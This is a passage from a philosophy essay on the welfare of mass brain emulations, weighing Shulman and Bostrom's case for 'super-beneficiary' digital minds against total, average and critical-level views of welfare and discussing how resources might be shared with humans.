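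The strictest view seems too strict, because it implies that having no future at all would be better than having one with trillions of wonderful lives and a single case of torture. But we can reject that view and still worry about Hanson's future. As Sotala and Gloor point out, a vast civilisation could contain more suffering than all of Earth's history even if only a small fraction of its people suffered.

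### Better uses of the same hardware

So far the comparison has been between a future with the emulations and one without them. But hardware that could run ten trillion emulations at +0.5 could run other kinds of minds instead. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers could design "super-beneficiaries", minds that get far more welfare than humans do from the same resources.

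Part of their case is that pain may have evolved to be more intense than pleasure. Evolution gave humans feelings that helped them reproduce, and an animal can lose its chance of reproducing much faster than it can gain one. A few moments in a fire may kill it, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Boredom and tolerance also wear pleasures down. Engineers wouldn't have to copy these limits, and might even make pleasures as intense as the worst torments are now.

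*Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, makes a similar point. It says that evolution made creatures suffer when they have fewer resources than they are adapted to use, and that a respectable civilisation would break this link. An emulation on a subsistence wage could then be poor but very happy.

The argument doesn't depend only on pleasure. For people who think welfare consists of satisfied desires, Shulman and Bostrom suggest minds with very easily satisfied desires, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Many readers will take this as an objection to that theory of welfare rather than a reason to build the minds. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are a more promising basis for the argument, since a mind that never loses interest might have more of all three than any human.

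Suppose the hardware for the ten trillion emulations could instead run one trillion minds at +50. Their total welfare would be 50 trillion, ten times the emulations' total. The change would also be an improvement on the average and critical-level views. On all three views, then, running the emulations when the happier minds were available would be a serious mistake, even if the emulations' lives are worth living.

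Some people who care only about how well particular people's lives go could reach a similar verdict. Greaves describes theories that count how far each person falls short of the best life she could have had. If engineers could have given the same emulation a life at +50 but gave her one at +0.5, she has lost 49.5. However, some of these theories also imply that we have a reason not to create someone with an excellent life if she could have had a better one, which is hard to believe. And if the happier minds would be different individuals, their better lives don't count as a loss to the emulations.

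Hanson could fairly reply that nobody may be able to choose the better alternative. In a competitive market, a mind that is very happy but bad at contract law wouldn't earn enough to cover its running costs, so someone would have to pay for it or require employers to use it. If the only realistic alternative is that the hardware never gets built, the comparison with super-beneficiaries is no objection to running the emulations, but it is a strong one if governments or owners could make the workers much happier at little cost and don't.

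Building super-beneficiaries could also be dangerous for everyone else. A simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which these minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the new minds everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. A similarly small share might be enough to give existing low-wage emulations a comfortable retirement, so nobody would have to switch them off to make room for happier minds. Shulman and Bostrom would also want any such agreement to guard against the use of the technology to create suffering, because engineers who could produce bliss very efficiently might be able to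 do the same with misery.
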